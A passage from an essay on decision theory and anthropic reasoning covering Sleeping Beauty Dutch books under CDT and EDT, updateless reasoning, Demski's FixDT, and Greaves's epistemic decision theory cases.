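| EDT thirder | Left $1.00, Right $2.67 | Left $1.67, Right $2.67 |

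The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer follow the best plan in both games because each counts the extra awakening on tails once. The CDT thirder counts it in her probabilities, while the EDT halfer counts it in her payoffs by assuming that she makes the same choice on both days. The CDT halfer leaves it out, so she wrongly chooses Left in the $3 game. The EDT thirder counts it twice, in both her probabilities and her payoffs, so she wrongly chooses Right in the $5 game.

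Conitzer proves that a CDT thirder always follows the best plan in games of this kind, where each act adds its own amount to the total and doesn't affect later awakenings. In a companion paper, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015), he credits Briggs with proving in 2010 that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are both safe from Dutch books if every awakening looks the same.

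An EDT thirder can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her $17 if the coin lands heads, against a loss of $14 if it lands tails, and she accepts. On each awakening, he offers her $6 if it landed tails, against a loss of $19 if it landed heads. She assumes that if the coin landed tails, she takes this bet on both days, so she values it at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19 = $1.67 and accepts again. She ends up $2 poorer whichever way the coin lands.

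Beauty's losses don't show whether she should give up thirding or EDT, since changing either would prevent them. Bets can test a belief rule only together with the decision rule that uses it. Debates about Beauty's beliefs therefore repeatedly involve decision theory. For example, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the answer 1/2, responds to a Dutch book against halfers by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

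### Three theories that almost agree

Researchers have summarized these results as CDT with SIA = EDT with SSA = UDT 1.0, where SSA uses the narrowest reference class. The equation is correct in that an agent already following the best policy would see no reason to change it under any of the three. But an agent can also see no reason to change a worse policy, because the theories differ in how well they coordinate an agent's choices.

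A driver is on a road with two identical exits, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He gets $1 if he leaves at the first, $0 if he leaves at the second, and $2 if he drives past both. Suppose he plans to leave at any exit he sees. With CDT and SIA, he is certain that he is at the first exit, and he expects that if he drives on, he will leave at the second and get nothing, so he takes the first exit for $1. With EDT and SSA, he assumes that if he drives on here, he will also drive on at the next exit, so he drives on and gets $2.

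EDT with SSA has a similar weakness when the observations differ. In the game that pays $10 or $20 only if the agent's answers on heads and tails match, an agent that plans to answer "$10" both times and treats its other answer as fixed will keep answering "$10". A UDT 1.0 agent can do better if it treats the two answers as linked.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out the ranking formally. Every policy that is best in advance is stable for an EDT halfer, and every policy stable for an EDT halfer is stable for a CDT thirder, but neither statement holds in reverse. They show that a policy stable for an EDT halfer is like a plan for a team with one member for each observation, where no member can gain by changing their own part alone. The weaker standards are attractive in practice because finding the best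 policy in such games is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Linking choices made on different evidence

An EDT agent could try to coordinate better by treating choices made after different observations as linked. This removed the double count in the calculator case, but Conitzer shows that it can also create one.

In his example, Beauty wakes twice, each time in a coloured room. Half the time, one room is grey and the other is white or black, with equal probability. The rest of the time, one is white and the other black, in random order. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she may spend $24 on a ticket that pays $33 if her two rooms are white and black. Always buying loses $24 half the time and gains $18 the other half, so its expected value is −$3.

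Beauty wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that there is a 2/3 chance that her other room is black. If she takes buying a ticket here as evidence that she would also buy one in a black room, the ticket is worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she buys it. This calculation omits the case in which her rooms are black and grey, which she has ruled out, and where buying in the black room would have lost $24. A bookmaker who also offers her a suitable bet on Sunday can exploit this mistake to guarantee that she loses money.

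Halfers and thirders have the same beliefs here, so switching from one to the other doesn't help. Beauty could hold her black-room choice fixed, as the EDT halfer of Tewolde and colleagues does, and give up some coordination. Or she could evaluate the policy with her prior.

A similar problem can arise for agents that update only on calculations. Suppose two copies each try to prove a different statement. The statements are independent, each is 50% likely to be true, and a copy always succeeds if its statement is true. One copy succeeds and now thinks there is a 50% chance that both statements are true. If they are, the other copy has also found a proof and will make the same bet, so the successful copy accepts odds of 2 to 1 that both are true. Before either copy began, the policy of betting after a successful proof broke even at 1 to 1.

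### Choosing whether one exists

Updating can go further wrong if the agent's choice affects whether it gets to choose. Suppose you wake in the year 2100, and Omega hands you a button that costs $1 to press. Omega says that either humanity flourished and it predicted you would press, or humanity destroyed itself and it predicted you wouldn't. In any other case, it would have woken you without giving you the button. Your prior for each fate was 0.5, and Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time.

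An agent that conditions on having the button, and then on each choice in turn, finds a 99% chance that humanity flourished if it presses and a 1% chance if it doesn't, so it presses to save humanity. But humanity's fate doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The policy only affects in which cases Omega hands over the button, and pressing costs an average of 50 cents under the prior. An agent that keeps its prior therefore doesn't press.

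One might defend updating by reading it as a kind of indifference. The agent keeps its prior probabilities for all worlds, but gives zero value to whatever happens in worlds where no version of it is making its present observation. If its policy doesn't affect the chance of that observation, this leads to the same choices as conditioning, because conditioning only divides each option's total value by that chance. An agent that has seen tails in counterfactual mugging would give the heads branch zero value and refuse to pay.

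This agent still presses the button, because it values humanity's survival only in worlds where it has the button. Most people, by contrast, would care what happened to humanity even if Omega had never given them the button.

The zero is also arbitrary. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button, and life in that world has a utility of −1. The agent compares −1 with 0 and doesn't press. If we add 2 to every utility, it compares 1 with 0 and presses. An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility never changes its choice when every outcome gains the same amount.

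EDT with SIA gives a similar result when an agent can copy itself. Suppose the agent has $10 for charity but could spend it on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. If it wins, it plans to make 1,000 copies of itself, each in the same state of mind as an agent deciding whether to buy. Supposing it buys, SIA makes it 91% confident of winning, because many more observers share its evidence if it wins. It therefore values the ticket at $91 instead of $1, and buys it.

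### Does a bad bet show a bad belief?

DiGiovanni accepts that EDT agents who update will take strange bets, but he denies that this discredits their beliefs. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, she wakes up thinking that tails is more likely and that her choice has more influence if the coin landed tails. He sees no reason for her to ignore either consideration. This reply is harder to accept for the copies with calculators, who would lose heavily over many bets, although they too would commit themselves if they knew in advance about the series of bets.

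His stronger argument is that beliefs shouldn't depend on what the agent values or how it makes decisions. To bet at 99 to 1, an EDT agent that cares about its copies needs a probability of 0.5, whereas a selfish agent needs 0.99, even though both have read the same display. If the selfish agent became altruistic, it would have to change its probability for a mathematical claim. Someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct would have no clear probability to use.

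An agent that refuses to update can also give its evidence too little weight. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, God tosses a coin in front of ten people. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Anyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins a prize on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish agent that still gives heads a probability of 0.5 after getting a jacket will take the bet for any prize above $1. But before the toss, a plan to take the bet had a 5% chance of winning the prize and a 50% chance of losing $1, so the agent should take it only if the prize is more than $10.

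Conitzer also warns against judging beliefs by how much money an agent earns by acting on them. He describes a game with three indistinguishable awakenings in which a CDT agent always presses Right and gets $100, though always pressing Left would pay $200. He then adds a 1% chance that the agent is instead playing a second game, which pays $100 for each press of Left. An agent that mistakenly gives the second game a 99% chance will always press Left and earn more on average, but this doesn't make its belief correct. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz likewise denies that being open to a Dutch book makes Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

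Christiano's side can reply that the usual arguments for conditioning are about betting, so they can't support it where it leads to bad bets. The accuracy argument isn't about betting, but it gives no clear answer here, because Beauty has to decide whether being wrong twice is worse than being wrong once. Suppose her probability for heads is x and she uses the squared penalty. If she adds up the penalties from all her awakenings, she expects a total of 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5 × 2x², which is lowest at x = 1/3. If she averages them within each world, she expects 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x², which is lowest at x = 1/2.

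DiGiovanni instead bases the choice of rule on how likely "I" was to exist in a given world, and how likely I was to be each observer in it. If I was equally likely to be any of them, and was certain to exist wherever conditions allowed it, he gets SSA with a broad reference class. If I was more likely to exist in a world with more observers, he gets SIA. He admits that "How likely was I to exist?" is a strange question, but its answer doesn't depend on what bets are on offer.

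## Can beliefs and decisions be settled together?

DiGiovanni wants beliefs that don't depend on an agent's values or on how it makes decisions. Scott Garrabrant thinks beliefs sometimes have to depend on these things. In the comments on *Knowledge is Freedom*, his 2018 post about what it means to know something, he wrote that decision theory must come before a theory of belief, or alongside it.

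Garrabrant's example is a world in which magic works for you if and only if you believe that you can use it. Believers and nonbelievers there are both right, so evidence can't favour either belief, and an agent that only conditions on evidence will keep confirming whichever belief it started with. He thinks you should believe that you can do magic. The reason to prefer that belief is that magic is worth having, which is the kind of reason decision theory deals with.

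Garrabrant also claims that an agent's decision system should interact with its belief system or sit inside it, instead of working from the finished results of a self-contained belief system. He says that people are confused about decision theory and about how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself. He suspects that they will make more progress if they stop treating belief as the first problem and work on belief and decision together.

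The post applies this approach to knowledge. By Garrabrant's definition, an agent knows a fact if it can make its policy depend on that fact. The umbrella walker knows the forecast because, besides "always carry" and "never carry", she can follow the policy "carry if the forecast is 'rain'". By this definition, an agent with at least two options can't know its own act. If it did, it could follow the policy "pay if I refuse, and refuse if I pay", which is impossible.

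One reader objected to the magic example. Decision theory, he said, is for situations where the world judges an agent by its decisions. If the world can also judge the agent's internal state, no decision theory can be the best one, because the world could punish agents just for using it. He asked for other arguments, and Garrabrant gave four:

- An agent that proves what it will do before it decides can go wrong. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and it proves that it will take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. The agent takes the $5 for that reason, which makes the proof correct.
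- The justification for having probabilities should come from decision theory, as it does in the complete class theorems. Roughly, these show that if no other decision rule does at least as well in every state and better in some, a rule must amount to maximising expected utility under some prior.
- In the Sleeping Beauty problem, we should stop using the word "belief" and ask which gambles Beauty should take.
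- An agent can't think about everything, so it has to decide what to think about, and that decision affects what it ends up believing.

The reader found the arguments about proofs and about limited thinking strong, but thought the other two just sounded like UDT. The argument about limited thinking supports less than Garrabrant needs. An agent can choose which theorem to try to prove, just as the walker chooses to look out of the window, and then believe whatever it finds. Its decisions influence which evidence it gets, but unlike in the magic example, they don't have to influence how it interprets that evidence.

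### Choosing among accurate beliefs

Demski (2023), in *FixDT* (short for fixed-point decision theory), describes a theory built for cases like the magic one. Demski credits Garrabrant with the name and lists him first among the people behind the ideas.

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution. A FixDT agent starts with a function b, which I'll call its map. For any distribution p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is the distribution that would describe the world if it did. Where beliefs have no effect on the world, b(p) is the same for every p, and the map is just an ordinary prior. The agent then adopts a distribution that meets two constraints:

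1. Epistemic: p must be a fixed point of the map, so that b(p) = p. In other words, p must be accurate if the agent holds it.
2. Instrumental: of all the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility.

One of Demski's examples is a news network that reports which banks are likely to suffer a run. Its viewers have money in those banks, so its reports can start a run or prevent one. Suppose the network publishes a probability p that a bank will have a run this month. If p is 0.3 or less, the chance of a run is 0.1. If p is 0.7 or more, the chance is 0.9. Between those values, the chance is 2p − 0.5. A run costs $10 million.

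| Published probability | Resulting chance of a run | Accurate? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | No | $1 million |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | $1 million |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | No | $3 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | $5 million |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | No | $7 million |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | $9 million |

The network should publish 0.1, which has the lowest expected loss of the three fixed points. It may not publish 0, even if that would be reassuring, because the chance of a run would still be 0.1.

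A network that optimized only for accuracy might get stuck at whichever stable forecast is closer to where it started. Suppose it starts at 0.55 and keeps correcting its forecast to match the resulting chance. It moves to 0.6, then 0.7, and settles at 0.9. If it had started at 0.45, it would have moved to 0.4, then 0.3, and settled at 0.1. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, since a forecast slightly off either one returns to it. The fixed point at 0.5 is unstable, because any small error grows. The FixDT agent instead compares the two stable forecasts and picks the better one.

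Some maps have no fixed point. One example comes from the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the agent's probability is below 0.5, the sentence is certainly true, and otherwise it is certainly false, so no probability is accurate. Demski avoids this by requiring the map to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. The map may fall very steeply near 0.5 but may not jump. He defends this requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself.

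So far, the agent has chosen only a belief. Demski asks whether it could choose its acts in the same way. Suppose a robot's motor is wired to turn on whenever the robot's probability that it will turn on is above 0.75. Being certain that the motor will turn on is then a fixed point, and so is being certain that it won't. The robot turns the motor on by coming to believe that it will turn on. The agent therefore makes its decision while working out its probabilities, which leaves nothing for a second stage to decide.

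FixDT still needs a rule for supposing, which is part of the map. In Newcomb's problem, if the map links the contents of the opaque box to the agent's belief about what it will take, the agent takes one box, as an EDT agent does. If the map instead treats the contents as fixed, the agent takes both. Demski himself thinks FixDT does little better than EDT at cooperating with similar agents.

### Learning what a belief can change

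Demski is more worried about how the agent would get its map. A programmer could specify how the robot's motors respond, but Demski would like the robot to learn this itself. He imagines an agent that mixes several candidate maps and gives more weight to those that predict well, but the agent sees only what happens under the belief it adopts.

Suppose the news network gives equal weight to the true map and to a false one, on which the chance of a run is always halfway between the forecast and 0.9. The mixture's only fixed point is 0.9, so the network forecasts 0.9, and a run happens 90% of the time. Both maps give a 90% chance of a run at that forecast, so no outcome can change their weights, and the network never discovers that it could have forecast 0.1.

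Stable fixed points are easier to learn than unstable ones. When the agent's belief comes close to a stable fixed point, events turn out even closer to it, which rewards any map that pushes the agent in that direction. Near an unstable one, such maps are penalized. But the best outcome may be at an unstable point. In Demski's own version of the story, there are always about 5% more runs than the network forecasts, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers. To counter this, the executives tell them to report 10% below their honest estimate. Demski dislikes this remedy because the published numbers are no longer probabilities in any useful sense, and viewers who notice the policy can adjust them back up.

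Demski's readers were less troubled than he was. One described an agent that watches two devices without knowing which is which. One device does what the agent believes it will do, and the other behaves like a fair coin. As long as the responses have stable fixed points, the agent can tell from its record of what happened which device it controls. This reader saw no great harm in giving up on the unstable points. Another compared the unstable points to a bizarre ritual that would bring about utopia but that nobody ever tries. Demski accepted the comparison and said that such difficulties may be unavoidable.

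### A FixDT agent that has seen tails

Demski doesn't apply FixDT to counterfactual mugging, and he lists combining it with updateless reasoning as future work. But his two constraints imply an answer.

In his scheme, an observation is one more influence on the agent's probabilities, and given enough weight it works like conditioning. Once the agent has seen tails, every fixed point gives tails a probability of 1. The agent can't talk itself into believing heads, as it might with magic, because its beliefs don't affect the coin.

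The agent can still choose what to believe about its own act. If it is certain that it will pay, it pays, and the same holds for refusing. Either belief is accurate if held, so the epistemic constraint allows both. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so under the instrumental constraint the agent settles on "I will refuse". If the agent is instead uncertain, and pays with exactly the probability q that it expects, every q is a fixed point worth −100q dollars, so refusing (q = 0) is still best.

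Omega's prediction would match whichever belief the agent adopts, but as with EDT and TDT, this doesn't help, because the agent no longer assigns heads any probability. An infra-Bayesian agent would have recorded the value of the heads branch before discarding it, but FixDT's constraints don't preserve that value.

Now suppose the agent chooses its beliefs before the toss, from the prior, which gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. The agent can be certain either that it will pay on tails or that it will refuse.

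| Belief about tails | Accurate if held? | Value after seeing tails | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will pay" | Yes | −$100 | $4,950 |
| "I will refuse" | Yes | $0 | $0 |

This agent adopts "I will pay". If it makes the choice once and then only conditions, then when the coin lands tails it will still be certain that it will pay, and so it will. But Demski has in mind an agent that repeatedly selects a fixed point as it learns, and that agent would switch to "I will refuse" as soon as it saw tails. Nesov's agent also first hears of the game after the toss. To choose in advance, it would have had to choose for every game it might meet, as UDT 1.1 does.

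An agent that settles belief and choice in one step will therefore pay only if it also makes the joint choice from the prior and sticks to it. The magic example may have made the joint approach look more relevant to the mugging than it is. In that example the outcome depends on what the agent believes about magic, whereas Omega responds to what the agent would do, and the agent's belief about the coin was not the problem.

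### Denying a child in plain view

Philosophers have a version of this problem in which the agent cares only about accuracy. The accuracy argument for conditioning assumes that beliefs don't affect what is true. Hilary Greaves dropped that assumption in her 2013 paper on epistemic decision theory, which treats adopting a belief as a choice and scores that choice by the agent's expected accuracy.

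Her most troubling case is about Emily, who is walking through a garden where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If Emily's probability that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out to play. Emily has to settle on a probability that the child she can see is there and a probability that each of the ten will come out.

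Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work out her options with the squared penalty. If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten comes out with a chance of 0.5. The best she can do is give each a probability of 0.5, which incurs a penalty of 0.25 every time, or 2.5 in total. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that mistake. But all ten children are then sure to come out, and she can be certain of it, so her total penalty is only 1. In general, her expected penalty is

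1 + 3x − 1.5x²,

which is lowest at x = 0. If she picks her beliefs for their expected accuracy, she will deny the existence of a child she is looking at.

Greaves thinks that any plausible theory that bases rational belief on accuracy will imply that Emily should take this bribe, even though doing so seems plainly irrational. Konek and Levinstein reply that she has conflated how accurate a state of belief is with how much accuracy adopting it would bring about.

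They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Acts are supposed to make the world fit our desires, while beliefs, like the detective's record, are supposed to fit the world.

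On this view, a person's beliefs are irrational if her evidence should make her prefer different ones. If Emily denies the child, she knows that believing in all eleven children would be more accurate, so her beliefs are irrational. Adopting them might still be a clever act for someone who wanted only accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein regard that as a practical matter. Reading your sister's diary might also make your beliefs more accurate, but nobody thinks your beliefs are irrational if you leave it shut.

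Two more of Greaves's cases show how the questions differ. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his confidence that he will. Alice is up for promotion, but her boss dislikes confident people, so if her confidence that she will be promoted is x, her chance is 1 − x.

| Case | Best probability to adopt for accuracy | Probability Konek and Levinstein allow |
|---|---|---|
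| Emily, that the child is there | 0 | 1 |
| Bob, that he will make the leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice, that she will be promoted | 0.5 | 0.5 |

FixDT's epistemic constraint permits exactly the beliefs in the right-hand column. The child is on the grass whatever Emily believes, so her only fixed point has x = 1, and a FixDT agent would also turn down the bribe. The instrumental constraint matters in Bob's case, because every level of confidence is accurate if he holds it. He would presumably like to reach the other side, so under FixDT he should be certain that he will. Konek and Levinstein could agree that this is the best belief for Bob to adopt, but they would call it good practical advice rather than a requirement on his beliefs.

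One might object that their account makes Emily hold beliefs she knows will be less accurate overall, with an expected penalty of 2.5 instead of 1. They reply with an analogy to buying presents. You could give your partner socks, along with a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her desires perfectly, but you would have achieved the match in the wrong way.

Konek and Levinstein also accept that an agent may sometimes have no rational belief available. Suppose Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her confidence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise. She will then be wrong whatever she believes. They attribute this to the world rather than to their theory. FixDT's continuity requirement would give Alice a fixed point close to 0.5, but only if her map replaces the boss's abrupt switch with a gradual one.

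If Konek and Levinstein are right, there is no case for changing the mugged agent's beliefs, because whether it should hand over $100 is a question about acts.

### Choosing credences to fit a verdict

A tempting but less respectable way to settle belief and choice together is to decide what to do and then find probabilities that justify it. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines a friend who spent the weekend playing a new dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but he explains that it just seemed obvious he should play, so it made sense to put a higher probability on the outcomes where he won.

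DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make the same mistake when they treat a strong intuition about what to do as direct support for a theory. To say that you should do something is to say that you have good enough reasons to do it, so the support has to come from those reasons. An intuition can still help you find them. Someone who feels strongly that they should pay Omega may realise that they care about what a policy was worth before the coin toss. They then have to ask whether that concern is convincing in itself.

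By this standard, an agent that has seen tails reasons backwards if it gives heads a probability of 0.5 in order to justify paying Omega. So does a copy that ignores its calculator's display only because it would otherwise count the evidence twice under EDT. An updateless agent can avoid this mistake by agreeing that the coin certainly landed tails and defending its use of the prior as a claim about what matters in choosing.

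The objection mostly doesn't apply to FixDT either, because FixDT lets an agent's goals decide only between beliefs that would each be accurate if held. If accused of forecasting 0.1 because it doesn't want a run, the news network can reply that the chance of a run really is 0.1. The casino player can't defend his confidence this way, because it doesn't affect the dice.

Garrabrant's suggestion that we replace Beauty's beliefs with gambles is more open to the charge of circularity. If we pick her probability for heads by looking at which bets seem right, we can't then use that probability to explain why those bets are right. Garrabrant could answer that he is relying on the complete class theorems, which start from a general requirement on decision rules rather than a hunch about any particular bet.

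DiGiovanni is suspicious of some general requirements too. He says that when an agent's preferences lead to a bad pattern of choices across several situations, the pattern doesn't show what is wrong with the preferences in any one of them. He admits that this objection would arguably undermine most Dutch book arguments. The bookmaker's argument for conditioning is one of these, so someone who uses the objection against updateless agents may have to defend their own updating on grounds of accuracy alone.
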